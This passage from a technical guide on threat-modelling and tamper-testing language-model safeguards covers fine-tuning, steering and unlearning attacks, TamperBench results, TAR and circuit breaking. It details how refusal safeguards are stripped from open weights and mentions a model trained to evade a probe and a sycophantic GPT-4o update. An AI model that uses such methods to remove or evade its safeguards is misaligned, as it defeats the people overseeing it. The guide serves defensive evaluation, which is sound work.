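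| Insider, intruder or cloud provider | Change | Change | Change | Change | Change | Change | Change |
| Well-meaning developer | Change | Change | Change | Change | Change | Change | No |
| Model trained to evade the probe | Change, through training | No | Mismatch | No | No | No | No |

If the company sets its threshold from recent customer traffic, anyone who can send prompts can influence the threshold, which accounts for two entries in the calibration column. Using a fixed set of harmless prompts that customers can't add to or change removes both entries. The last row assumes that the model has no access to the company's machines. If the company also uses the model as an agent to maintain its servers, the model has an insider's access too.

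Each entry then needs a concrete scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises companies to specify who acts, which weakness they exploit, how, at what stage and with what estimated impact. In the entry for the well-meaning developer, an engineer might switch off the probe on a test server to run a speed test, then copy that server's settings to the one that serves business customers. Nothing would visibly break, so every business customer would use the model without the probe until somebody happened to check.

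The following table ranks the company's main scenarios. Likelihood and harm each run from 1 to 3, and the score is their product. The ratings are judgements about this imaginary company, and another operator would choose different ones.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Test or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's setting switches off the probe or vector on one route to the model | 3 | 3 | 9 | Automatic test requests on every route, and an alert when scores stop arriving |
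| A user finds wording that gets past both safeguards | 3 | 2 | 6 | Tests by people who know the probe and adapt to it |
| An ordinary update leaves the vector or threshold wrong for the new weights | 3 | 2 | 6 | New measurements of refusals, missed harmful requests and mistaken flags before the update goes live |
| An insider or intruder changes α or τ | 2 | 3 | 6 | Approval by two people, comparison with approved settings, and a log on a separate machine |
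| Fine-tuning weakens refusal in a customer's copy | 2 | 2 | 4 | Safety tests on every fine-tuned copy before anyone uses it |
| False alarms lead operators to switch the probe off | 2 | 2 | 4 | Regular measurement on stored harmless prompts, and a written rule on who may disable the probe |
| A supplier's weights or data weaken the safeguard for one topic | 1 | 3 | 3 | Detection rates for each topic, measured on secret harmful prompts |
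| Training teaches the model to evade the probe | 1 | 3 | 3 | A rule that probe scores never enter the training reward |
| Memory faults alter the weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | Regular comparison of the weights in memory with an approved copy |

The developer's mistake comes first because it can happen without an attacker, affects everyone on the route and can last for months. An insider gets a 2 for likelihood because someone at xAI has already bypassed a review process. A user who rewords a request gets a 2 for harm because each success affects one conversation, although a method that spreads online would get a 3.

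These scores help the company decide what to do first, but multiplication is a crude way to combine them because it gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same total of 3. The company should therefore provide a control for every scenario with a harm of 3, whatever its total.

### The same model with open weights

If the company and its licensor publish the weights, the probe, the steering vector and the code to run them, anyone who downloads these files can change every asset in their own copy. The differences between the rows of the first table then largely disappear, as do most of the controls in the second.

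Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how much control of the deployment they need. Safeguards built into the weights need the least. All the others need control that a developer gives up by publishing the model. In a May 2025 report on protecting a hosted model, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws, threat intelligence and rapid response. After an open release, outsiders can still report flaws, but the developer cannot fix copies that people already have.

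Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

| Control | While the company hosts the model | After an open release |
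|---|---|---|
| Probe and threshold | Block flagged answers | Users can delete them from the code |
| Steering vector | Raises the tendency to refuse | Users can set its strength to zero |
| Account checks and bans | Keep known abusers out | None, since anyone can run the model |
| Logs and alerts | Reveal misuse and faults | The company sees nothing on other people's machines |
| Patches and withdrawal | Reach every user | Old copies keep working |
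| Approval by two people and comparison with approved files | Protect the running model | Protect only the company's own copy and the files it publishes |
| Trained refusal | Works on every route | Works until somebody changes the weights or activations |
| Missing knowledge | Limits every user | Limits users until somebody teaches or supplies the material |

Deliberate removal of the safeguards also moves to the top of the ranking, with a likelihood of 3, because Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The harm depends on what the model can do without them, which the company has to measure before the release. If it rates the harm a 3, the probe and steering vector are no reason to lower that rating, because a malicious user will leave them out.

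The probe and steering vector can still help honest users who want a safe model. These users risk accidental damage to the mechanism, which becomes more likely as different people successively modify copies of the model. They may also mistake an altered copy for the official one. The company can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users can check that their download matches. This works only if they get the fingerprint from a source that the person who altered the file does not control. It also doesn't stop a user who wants the altered version from using it.

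Casper and colleagues discuss releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how a limited group uses it and improve the safeguards before making the weights public. Our company can use the hosted period for this. Logs, bans and withdrawal will no longer work after that period ends.

### Mistakes that leave gaps

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a threat model should assume that the attacker knows the defence. Ignoring this is a common mistake. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who knows the probe, the layer it reads and its threshold. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack with full knowledge of the system *white-box* and one with little or no knowledge *black-box*. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, but recommend white-box analysis for testing a system against the worst case. The company should test the mechanism against both kinds of attack.

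Many developers have also tested only the unmodified model. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models were testing them thoroughly with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recommends tampering tests for models that are open, that customers can fine-tune, or that might leak. Our company's hosted model meets the last two conditions. The paper also notes that tests with prompts alone give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because nobody can try every prompt. Even if a hosted model's weights are secure, tampering can serve as a stress test, just as engineers test buildings and other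 safety-critical systems under more stress than they expect in use.

Listing only the main product leaves another gap. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the contractor platforms, according to The Next Web, and in August the company revised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". An inventory should cover test servers, contractor tools, backup systems and partners' access, because any of them may lack the safeguards.

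A threat model should also state what it leaves out, so that readers don't apply a good result to a threat that nobody tested. *TERMon* covers faults in stored weights but explicitly excludes faults in activations, arithmetic units and control flow, so an operator can see that those need another control. Shire and Kim exclude attackers who know the secret test prompts, and say that they assume the attacker's access without showing that anybody has it.

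Threat models also go out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls for regular updates as attack methods change and as AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. Our company should review its tables on a fixed schedule and whenever it updates the model, adds a way to access it, changes a supplier or has an incident.

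## Test whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

In a tampering test, a developer changes the weights or activations of a copy of a model, as an attacker or a careless colleague might, and measures what the copy will do. The company in the previous section needs such a test even while it hosts the model. For an open release, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary, because people who download a model can turn it into many variants, all of which the developer has to consider.

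### Designing the test

The developer has to decide which classes of tampering to test. Fine-tuning on harmful examples is the obvious one. The *Framework* adds steering, direct editing of the weights, pruning (removing weights that contribute little), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), distillation (training another model to imitate this one), merging with other models, and planting a backdoor. A good result for one class does not show that the safeguards will survive the others. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built to resist fine-tuning can fail against other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal states using far fewer resources.

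The developer also needs a measure of harm. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a common test that they applied to 21 open-weight models, used a grader called StrongREJECT. A second language model reads each answer to a harmful request, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores

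(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

so an answer rated 5 and 4 scores 7/8, or about 0.88. The model's harmfulness is its average over all the requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Measuring only harmfulness is misleading, because tampering can damage the model's abilities as well as its safeguards. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings only to maximise harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. A model in that state will agree to almost any request but can give little useful help. They therefore counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

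In an example with invented numbers, a model has an accuracy of 0.50, so the cap requires at least 0.45, and a tester tries three settings of one attack.

| Setting | Harmfulness | Accuracy | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.50 | Yes |
| B | 0.81 | 0.46 | Yes |
| C | 0.93 | 0.21 | No |

The result to report is 0.81. A tester who tried only setting A would report 0.35 and might conclude that the safeguard had held, but an attacker who fails with one setting can try another. This has been a problem in the field. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, using a program that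 chose the next settings based on earlier results. They tried only one setting for attacks on the internal representation of the prompt, which took seven to eight times the resources per run, so the mild results for those attacks may understate how effective they are.

Each model has two summary figures. The worst case is the highest harmfulness that any attack reached. It matters most for an open release because one successful attack is enough and others can copy it. The average over the malicious attacks roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would have to do. A defence that stops five attacks out of six leaves the worst case unchanged but lowers the average, which may help against attackers with little time or skill.

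Both figures describe the model only after the attack has finished. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead measures safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and combines the measurements into one number, the "tamper resistance integral". This number can distinguish a safeguard that fails immediately from one that fails slowly, whereas a test at the end may give both the same score.

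### What happened to 21 models

The 21 models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters (weights) and came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack. Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways. Two used harmless fine-tuning, two used openly harmful fine-tuning, and one used harmful fine-tuning in another language. Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with ideas from prompt attacks. The ninth was the attack on the prompt's internal representation.

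Every model had a worst case above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, with averages between 0.82 and 0.85. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its average of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.82 and 0.81 for the two kinds of openly harmful fine-tuning. So a developer with a small budget can learn most of what matters by testing one ordinary kind of harmful fine-tuning, provided they search the settings thoroughly.

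Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, with little loss of capability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after this fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Hossain and colleagues picked the most damaging settings here too, so 0.35 reflects an unlucky choice of settings rather than a typical one. The result still supports the previous section's rule that the company should test every fine-tuned copy before anyone uses it, even if the customer's data look harmless.

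A less capable model can score lower without being more resistant to tampering. Among Qwen3 base models, which have had only pretraining, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.84. Their refusal rates were nearly equal, at 0.12 and 0.10. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

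Safety training had no consistent effect on harmfulness after tampering either. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were generally less harmful than their base versions. In the Llama family they were generally more harmful, apparently because they had learned to answer questions better and kept that skill after tampering removed their refusals.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one test of coding fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro scores did not track scores on LAB-Bench, which tests research skills in biology. A developer worried about biological weapons therefore needs a separate measure of biology, because a tampered model could lose its biology skills while staying within the cap on MMLU-Pro loss, or keep them while exceeding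 it.

### Larger models

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. After jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and the smaller version 0.89. Two models and two attacks provide limited evidence, but the results give no sign that safeguards hold up better in larger models.

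Size does affect how much danger the safeguard was holding back. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate this by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = compliance with dangerous requests × accuracy on related technical questions

The *safety gap* is the difference that removing a model's safeguards makes to the product of its dangerous knowledge and its compliance with dangerous requests. The two factors need to be measured separately because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it could answer, or agree to one that it can't. To measure knowledge, the researchers ask harmless technical questions and take the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, so refusals do not hide what it knows.

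In tests of Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% with the safeguards and rose to as much as 95% without them. Multiplying accuracy by compliance, a model at 55% accuracy would go from 0.03 to 0.52 when the safeguards are removed, and one at 85% would go from 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look about equally safe with their safeguards in place, so testing only the finished model hides how the risk grows with size. The same pattern appeared in the Qwen2.5 family.

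The product is a rough estimate. A model can get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, and choosing the right option is easier than giving usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, which the multiple-choice scores did not show. The loss was smaller in larger models, and a method that edits the weights without training caused almost none. A tampering test should therefore include some questions that the model answers in its own words.

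Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if tampered with. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model remained weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, it may have been slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

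This kind of test suits a release decision better than a harmfulness score does, because it allows for the safeguards failing completely and compares the model's remaining ability with what people can already get. However, the result applies only to August 2025. Better fine-tuning methods could later bring out more of the same model's ability, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

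### Seven defences under attack

Five of the 21 models already had special protection. One used circuit breaking, which had resisted prompt attacks well in its inventors' tests. After malicious tampering, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful requests, and the model with circuit breaking refused about as few. So a defence can resist prompt attacks well and still add almost no protection once an attacker has the weights.

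Hossain and colleagues then implemented seven defences, using the settings their inventors recommended, and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. All seven alter the model's training before release, so they could in principle protect an open-weight model. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended figure on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

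The last two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, seriously damaged the Llama models. MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, no better than guessing among ten options, yet average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70.

Some of these defences should be judged more leniently because their inventors designed them for other threats. RSN-Tune is meant to protect against harmless fine-tuning, and CRL against attacks through the prompt and its internal representation. The damage attributed to CTRL also appeared when Hossain and colleagues trained on the same data without the defence, so the data or the training settings may have caused it. FAR.AI's *Saad Hossain* page, which summarised the project in February 2026, called CRL (under its earlier name, Triplet) the strongest of the defences. In the version published that August, a protected model released by CRL's inventors averaged 0.85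 under malicious tampering, the same as the undefended model. It did better than the undefended model under harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 instead of 0.35.

The defences worked better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the fine-tuning and allowed only a small share of harmful data, then searched for the best settings of two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR. They searched again for the best attack on each resulting model, so that each defence was not tested only against the attack used to prepare it. With tuned settings, Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the capability loss from the defences in five of six cases. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82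 or higher for every version.

This partial success is of no use for an open release, where nobody can limit the attack. It could matter for our company's fine-tuning service, because the company sees the customers' data and decides how long training runs, so it can keep an attacker closer to the weak version of the attack. The company would have to repeat the test under its own limits, because the results for Booster differed so much between two models of the same size.

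### Judging a trade between safety and usefulness

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a good defence to practise on because it is the only one with a clear effect on the worst case. It trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TAR, reported that the model's safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning while its harmless abilities remained intact.

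Hossain and colleagues tested the protected version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defense's inventors released. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But before tampering, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45.

Part of the measured loss came from the marking. In 22% of its answers, the protected model failed to give the letter of an option as instructed, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. When a language model marked the answers by their content, the protected model's score rose to 0.24. Guessing would give about 0.10, so the protected model scored about 0.14 above guessing, compared with about 0.35 for the undefended model. That margin was still about 60% smaller. The paper that introduced the protection reported a smaller loss on MMLU, an easier test, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

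The next step is to find out why harmfulness fell, because a damaged model gives poor answers to everybody, which lowers the score without any safeguard at work. Damage doesn't fully explain TAR's effect. After malicious tampering, its model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Since refusals score 0, its average harmfulness was at most 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. With a different grader, the averages were 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. Most attacks therefore did noticeably worse against TAR, but at least one still reached 0.76. A developer needs both the average and the worst case to see that TAR helps and that an attack still works.

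The fair comparison for TAR is an undefended model with the same MMLU-Pro score, not the much more capable model it came from. A developer who can accept a score of 0.24 could instead publish a smaller undefended model, which would be cheaper to run and would also give attackers poorer answers.

On these figures, TAR is a poor choice for a public release because honest users lose more than half of the model's measured knowledge and a determined attacker still gets harmful answers. The higher refusal rate is encouraging for research, since it suggests that training can make refusal more durable. Anyone who claims that a later method keeps this benefit should report scores on MMLU-Pro or a similar benchmark before and after the defence, with the answers marked by content.

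### Tests on knowledge that models had unlearned

The design of these tests draws heavily on work by Che and colleagues, who in 2025 compared tampering and prompt attacks on the same models. Most of their work concerned *unlearning*, training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and saved the model at eight stages of each method. With a TAR model from that method's inventors, this gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

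They scored each method before the attacks by

(loss of dangerous knowledge − loss of usefulness) / (original dangerous knowledge − guessing)

A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. Dangerous knowledge is measured as the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test on which the original model got 0.70, or 0.45 above chance. Usefulness combines three general tests, with half the weight on conversation quality. Circuit breaking, which can also be used for unlearning, lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 0.44 and usefulness by only 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. TAR lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 0.42 and usefulness by 0.38, so it scored 0.09. Che and colleagues note that the TAR models often had trouble writing fluently.

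The best prompt attack raised the circuit-breaking model's WMDP-Bio score only from 0.26 to 0.28, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, almost its level before circuit breaking. Someone who had tested with prompts alone would have thought the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer recovered more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model useful. TAR resisted tampering best, at 0.36, but Che and colleagues did not consider this remarkable because the model could barely hold a conversation. Hossain and colleagues later reached a similar view using different tests.

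Tampering by fine-tuning also needed only a few runs of the model, while the automated prompt attacks needed hundreds or thousands, so compute is a weak reason to leave tampering out of the tests.

Che and colleagues used a handful of fixed settings and a single starting model. Hossain and colleagues later extended these results by searching for settings separately for each model, covering three model families and capping the loss of capability, but they tested refusal, not unlearning. Neither group tested filtered pretraining data, the defence that seemed to best meet the requirements of computer security. Unlearning removes knowledge the model has already acquired, so its failure does not show that filtering also fails.

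### What tampering reveals about a hosted model

Tampering can also help stress-test a hosted model whose weights are secure. Che and colleagues reason that if tampering usually brings out at least as much harmful behaviour as prompts do, it gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve.

Their results support this for the attacks they tried. On 64 of the 65 unlearning models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The British AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. In a smaller experiment with nine models trained for refusal or compliance, fine-tuning again did at least as well on all but one, a model trained to comply with everything.

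The claim is weaker than "64 of 65" suggests. All the models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs, so they are not 65 independent cases. The estimate also failed for Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack, because fine-tuning usually did not exceed it. On the Institute's own biology questions, most kinds of tampering predicted the results only weakly. Tampering results are therefore evidence about single prompts on a similar task, and they do not set an upper limit.

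In TamperBench, every model scored above 0.74 after a thorough search, including those that resist prompts well. An estimate that is high for every model is cautious, but a host can't use it to tell which of two models is safer against its customers. Che and colleagues found that two milder forms of tampering, pruning and harmless fine-tuning, did not always succeed more than prompt attacks. However, their success correlated with that of the prompt attacks, even the Institute's private one. A host could therefore use them to compare models, with harmful fine-tuning as the stress test.

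*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering generally puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce, so steering needs separate treatment. Researchers have often taken the ease of steering a model out of its refusals as a sign that its safety training is fragile, and by implication that users could get round it too, but it does not by itself show that prompts could have the same effect.

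A model accepts only a limited length of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. The activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. In the example from the first section, steering moved a request's activation from (2, 2) to (3.5, 4). A prompt could reproduce this state only if its activation were exactly (3.5, 4).

To show that a prompt almost never produces the same state as steering, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the steered state and the prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or nonzero for randomly chosen weights with probability 1. They construct one set of weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Earlier work showed that ordinary training preserves this kind of separation. The result covers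 steering vectors computed as a difference of means, the common method. Even a vector chosen to match some prompt at one token will almost surely fail to match it at the next.

In tests on three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations, but with steered ones it failed at the first token every time.

However, the proof covers only exact matches, and a user doesn't need an exact match to get a harmful answer. A nearby state might produce the same words, a question Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. The proof also ignores rounding in quantised models, though an experiment with one such model gave similar results. Most importantly, a prompt can produce the same behaviour through a different state. In one of their experiments, the prompts that overcame refusal produced activations further from the steered ones than the plain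 request did.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied the reverse question of when steering can imitate a prompt. They proved that, at a single attention head, a suitable shift to one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt, provided the rest of the context is held fixed. This does not contradict the other proof, because it covers only one component at one layer, and they did not try to show that the whole model would behave the same.

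Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. One prompt attack succeeded on none of 572 harmful requests, while steering succeeded on 91%. On the ordinary version, both succeeded on more than 90%. The extra training is therefore useful if the company hosts the model but of little value if it publishes the weights. Because a single "robustness" figure would hide this difference, Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting results for prompts and internal changes separately.

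The table below applies these findings to our company's hosted model.

| Test result | What the company may infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A thorough search over fine-tuning settings brings back little harmful behaviour | Single prompts of familiar kinds will probably do no better on the same task | Long conversations, other tasks and new kinds of attack |
| Fine-tuning brings back a lot | The ability is still in the weights, and a thief or a fine-tuning customer could recover it | Whether any prompt can bring it out |
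| Steering overcomes refusal | An insider or anyone with a copy of the weights could do the same | Whether users can get the same answers by another route |
| Prompt attacks fail | The safeguards withstand those attacks | What a better prompt attack, or any change to the weights, would achieve |

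## Choose training methods that make safeguards harder to remove

A model learns chemistry from an enormous amount of text during pretraining. Refusal training is much shorter and teaches the model when to withhold that knowledge, so anyone undoing it has to change only the refusal behavior. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described such training as a "wrapper" around largely unchanged abilities. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss fit this description. When Wallace and colleagues trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it could still do as well as before on a hard science test.

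A more durable safeguard has to affect the model's dangerous abilities themselves. Developers can try to disrupt or erase dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it, or they can keep it out of the pretraining data.

### Disrupting the states behind a harmful answer

Circuit breaking, which redirects the activations for harmful text, can take effect after a harmful answer has begun. Zou and colleagues found that activations often become much larger when circuit breaking takes effect, so an operator can detect it. They also included ordinary refusals in the behaviour to preserve, because leaving them out made the model more robust but damaged its other abilities.

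Circuit breaking suits a hosted model because many differently worded requests lead to similar internal states. It does little against someone who can train the model. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several protected models in five ways, prompt attacks succeeded on average 84.8% of the time against the model with circuit breaking and 72.5% of the time against the one with ordinary refusal training. Even harmless fine-tuning can remove the protection. When O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, training on unrelated text quickly brought the knowledge back.

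*Latent adversarial training* prepares the model for disturbed activations. In each round, an algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations h that makes the model produce the unwanted answer. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves safely despite the change:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L_safe(θ; h + δ) over all small δ

L_safe is a penalty for unsafe answers. The developer doesn't have to predict which prompts attackers will write, because the training covers a neighbourhood of internal states. But δ is small and the formula doesn't include changes to the weights, so the training doesn't directly protect against large steering vectors or fine-tuning. This fits the result in the previous section, where a model trained this way withstood a prompt attack but not steering. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding latent adversarial training to circuit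 breaking helped against some prompt attacks but made little difference overall.

### Unlearning

Unlearning requires one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. Some methods raise the model's prediction error on the first set. Others, such as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), push its activations on those texts towards random values. Nearly all also penalise changes on the second set.

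The table gives scores from Che and colleagues, whose comparison the previous section described. On the dangerous-biology test, guessing scores 0.25.

| Method | Dangerous biology | Same, after the best tampering attack | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
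| ELM | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

PB&J barely reduces the model's general ability, but tampering recovers most of the knowledge it removed. RMU keeps somewhat more of the knowledge hidden but makes the model noticeably worse at conversation. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not improve its resistance in these tests. None of these methods both withstands tampering and preserves the model's abilities. The knowledge returns after so little training that it seems never to have left the weights.

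### Training against simulated fine-tuning

TAR, the most durable method in the table, includes tampering in the training itself. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with a model that has already been through unlearning. They fine-tune a temporary copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. They then adjust the original weights so that a copy tampered with in the same way would be safer, and repeat the process 750 times with varied attacks. Their objective is

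minimise over θ: λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after simulated tampering, and the average runs over the attacks in the training set. The first term, L_TR, measures how unsafe the tampered copy is. The second, L_retain, protects useful abilities by penalizing the sum of the model's prediction error on harmless text and the squared distance between its new and original activations on that text. The two λ values weight the two terms.

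Suppose one version of the model has L_TR = 0.5 and L_retain = 1.0, and a more heavily protected version has 0.3 and 2.0. With λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1, the totals are 3.0 and 3.2, so minimizing the total selects the first version, which is more useful. With λ_TR = 6, the totals are 4.0 and 3.8, so it selects the more protected version. A developer can use the weights to choose a point on this trade-off, but the formula doesn't guarantee that an acceptable point exists.

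Tamirisa and colleagues found that L_TR worked better when it rewarded high *entropy* than when it rewarded high prediction error for the attacker. Entropy is high when the tampered model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Rewarding it kept the simulated attacker from making progress throughout the 64 steps. The more obvious choice, rewarding prediction error, disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, after which the error fell again.

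The method's developers tested the protected model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 500 steps. After the attacks, it averaged 35.2% on dangerous biology questions, compared with 64.9% for a model treated with RMU. The undefended model scored 70.5%. The protection was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and at some training speeds the simulation had not covered.

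Such gaps are expected because the average in the formula covers only the attacks that the developer simulated. Many different changes to the weights can make a safe model harmful, and the training objective doesn't reward resistance to changes it never samples. Even the resistance to sampled attacks may be shallow. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, traced some of TAR's resistance to instability in the first steps of fine-tuning. An ordinary variation in the training settings avoided the instability, and the knowledge came back. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remained brittle against kinds of tampering that involve no training.

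### Claimed and confirmed resistance

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version claims hundreds. That is close to the best independently tested resistance of any defence, which Casper and colleagues put at several hundred steps. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but these figures are not directly comparable with step counts, because one step usually covers many examples.

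A claim can fail in outside tests even when it was reported honestly. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, using its inventors' code. The published results showed no recovery for two of these attacks and a dangerous-biology score of about 45% for the third. Those results were within the range of the reruns, but the most successful run of every attack raised the score above 60%. An attacker can run an attack repeatedly and keep the best result, so a defender should report the most successful attack run as well as the average.

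They found the same problem with RepNoise, a method that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but its code always presented the examples in the same order. When they shuffled the order, some runs at two of the tested training speeds left the model almost as harmful as one without the protection.

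The format of a question can also hide a model's knowledge from testers. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on dangerous biology, no better than guessing, when testers gave it bare multiple-choice questions. It scored above 45% on the same questions when testers formatted them as a chat and read the full answers. A second version fixed this but produced garbled replies even to questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 4.8% on school-level mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Protecting the biology safeguard had also weakened another, as the second version complied with 32% of harmful requests outside biology on one test, up from 22%.

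Qi and colleagues suggest stating claims about tamper resistance the way makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, and a buyer can decide whether that level of protection is enough. A comparable claim for a model would specify the kinds of tampering, the range of settings, the number of repeated runs and the compute available to the attacker.

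### Keeping the knowledge out

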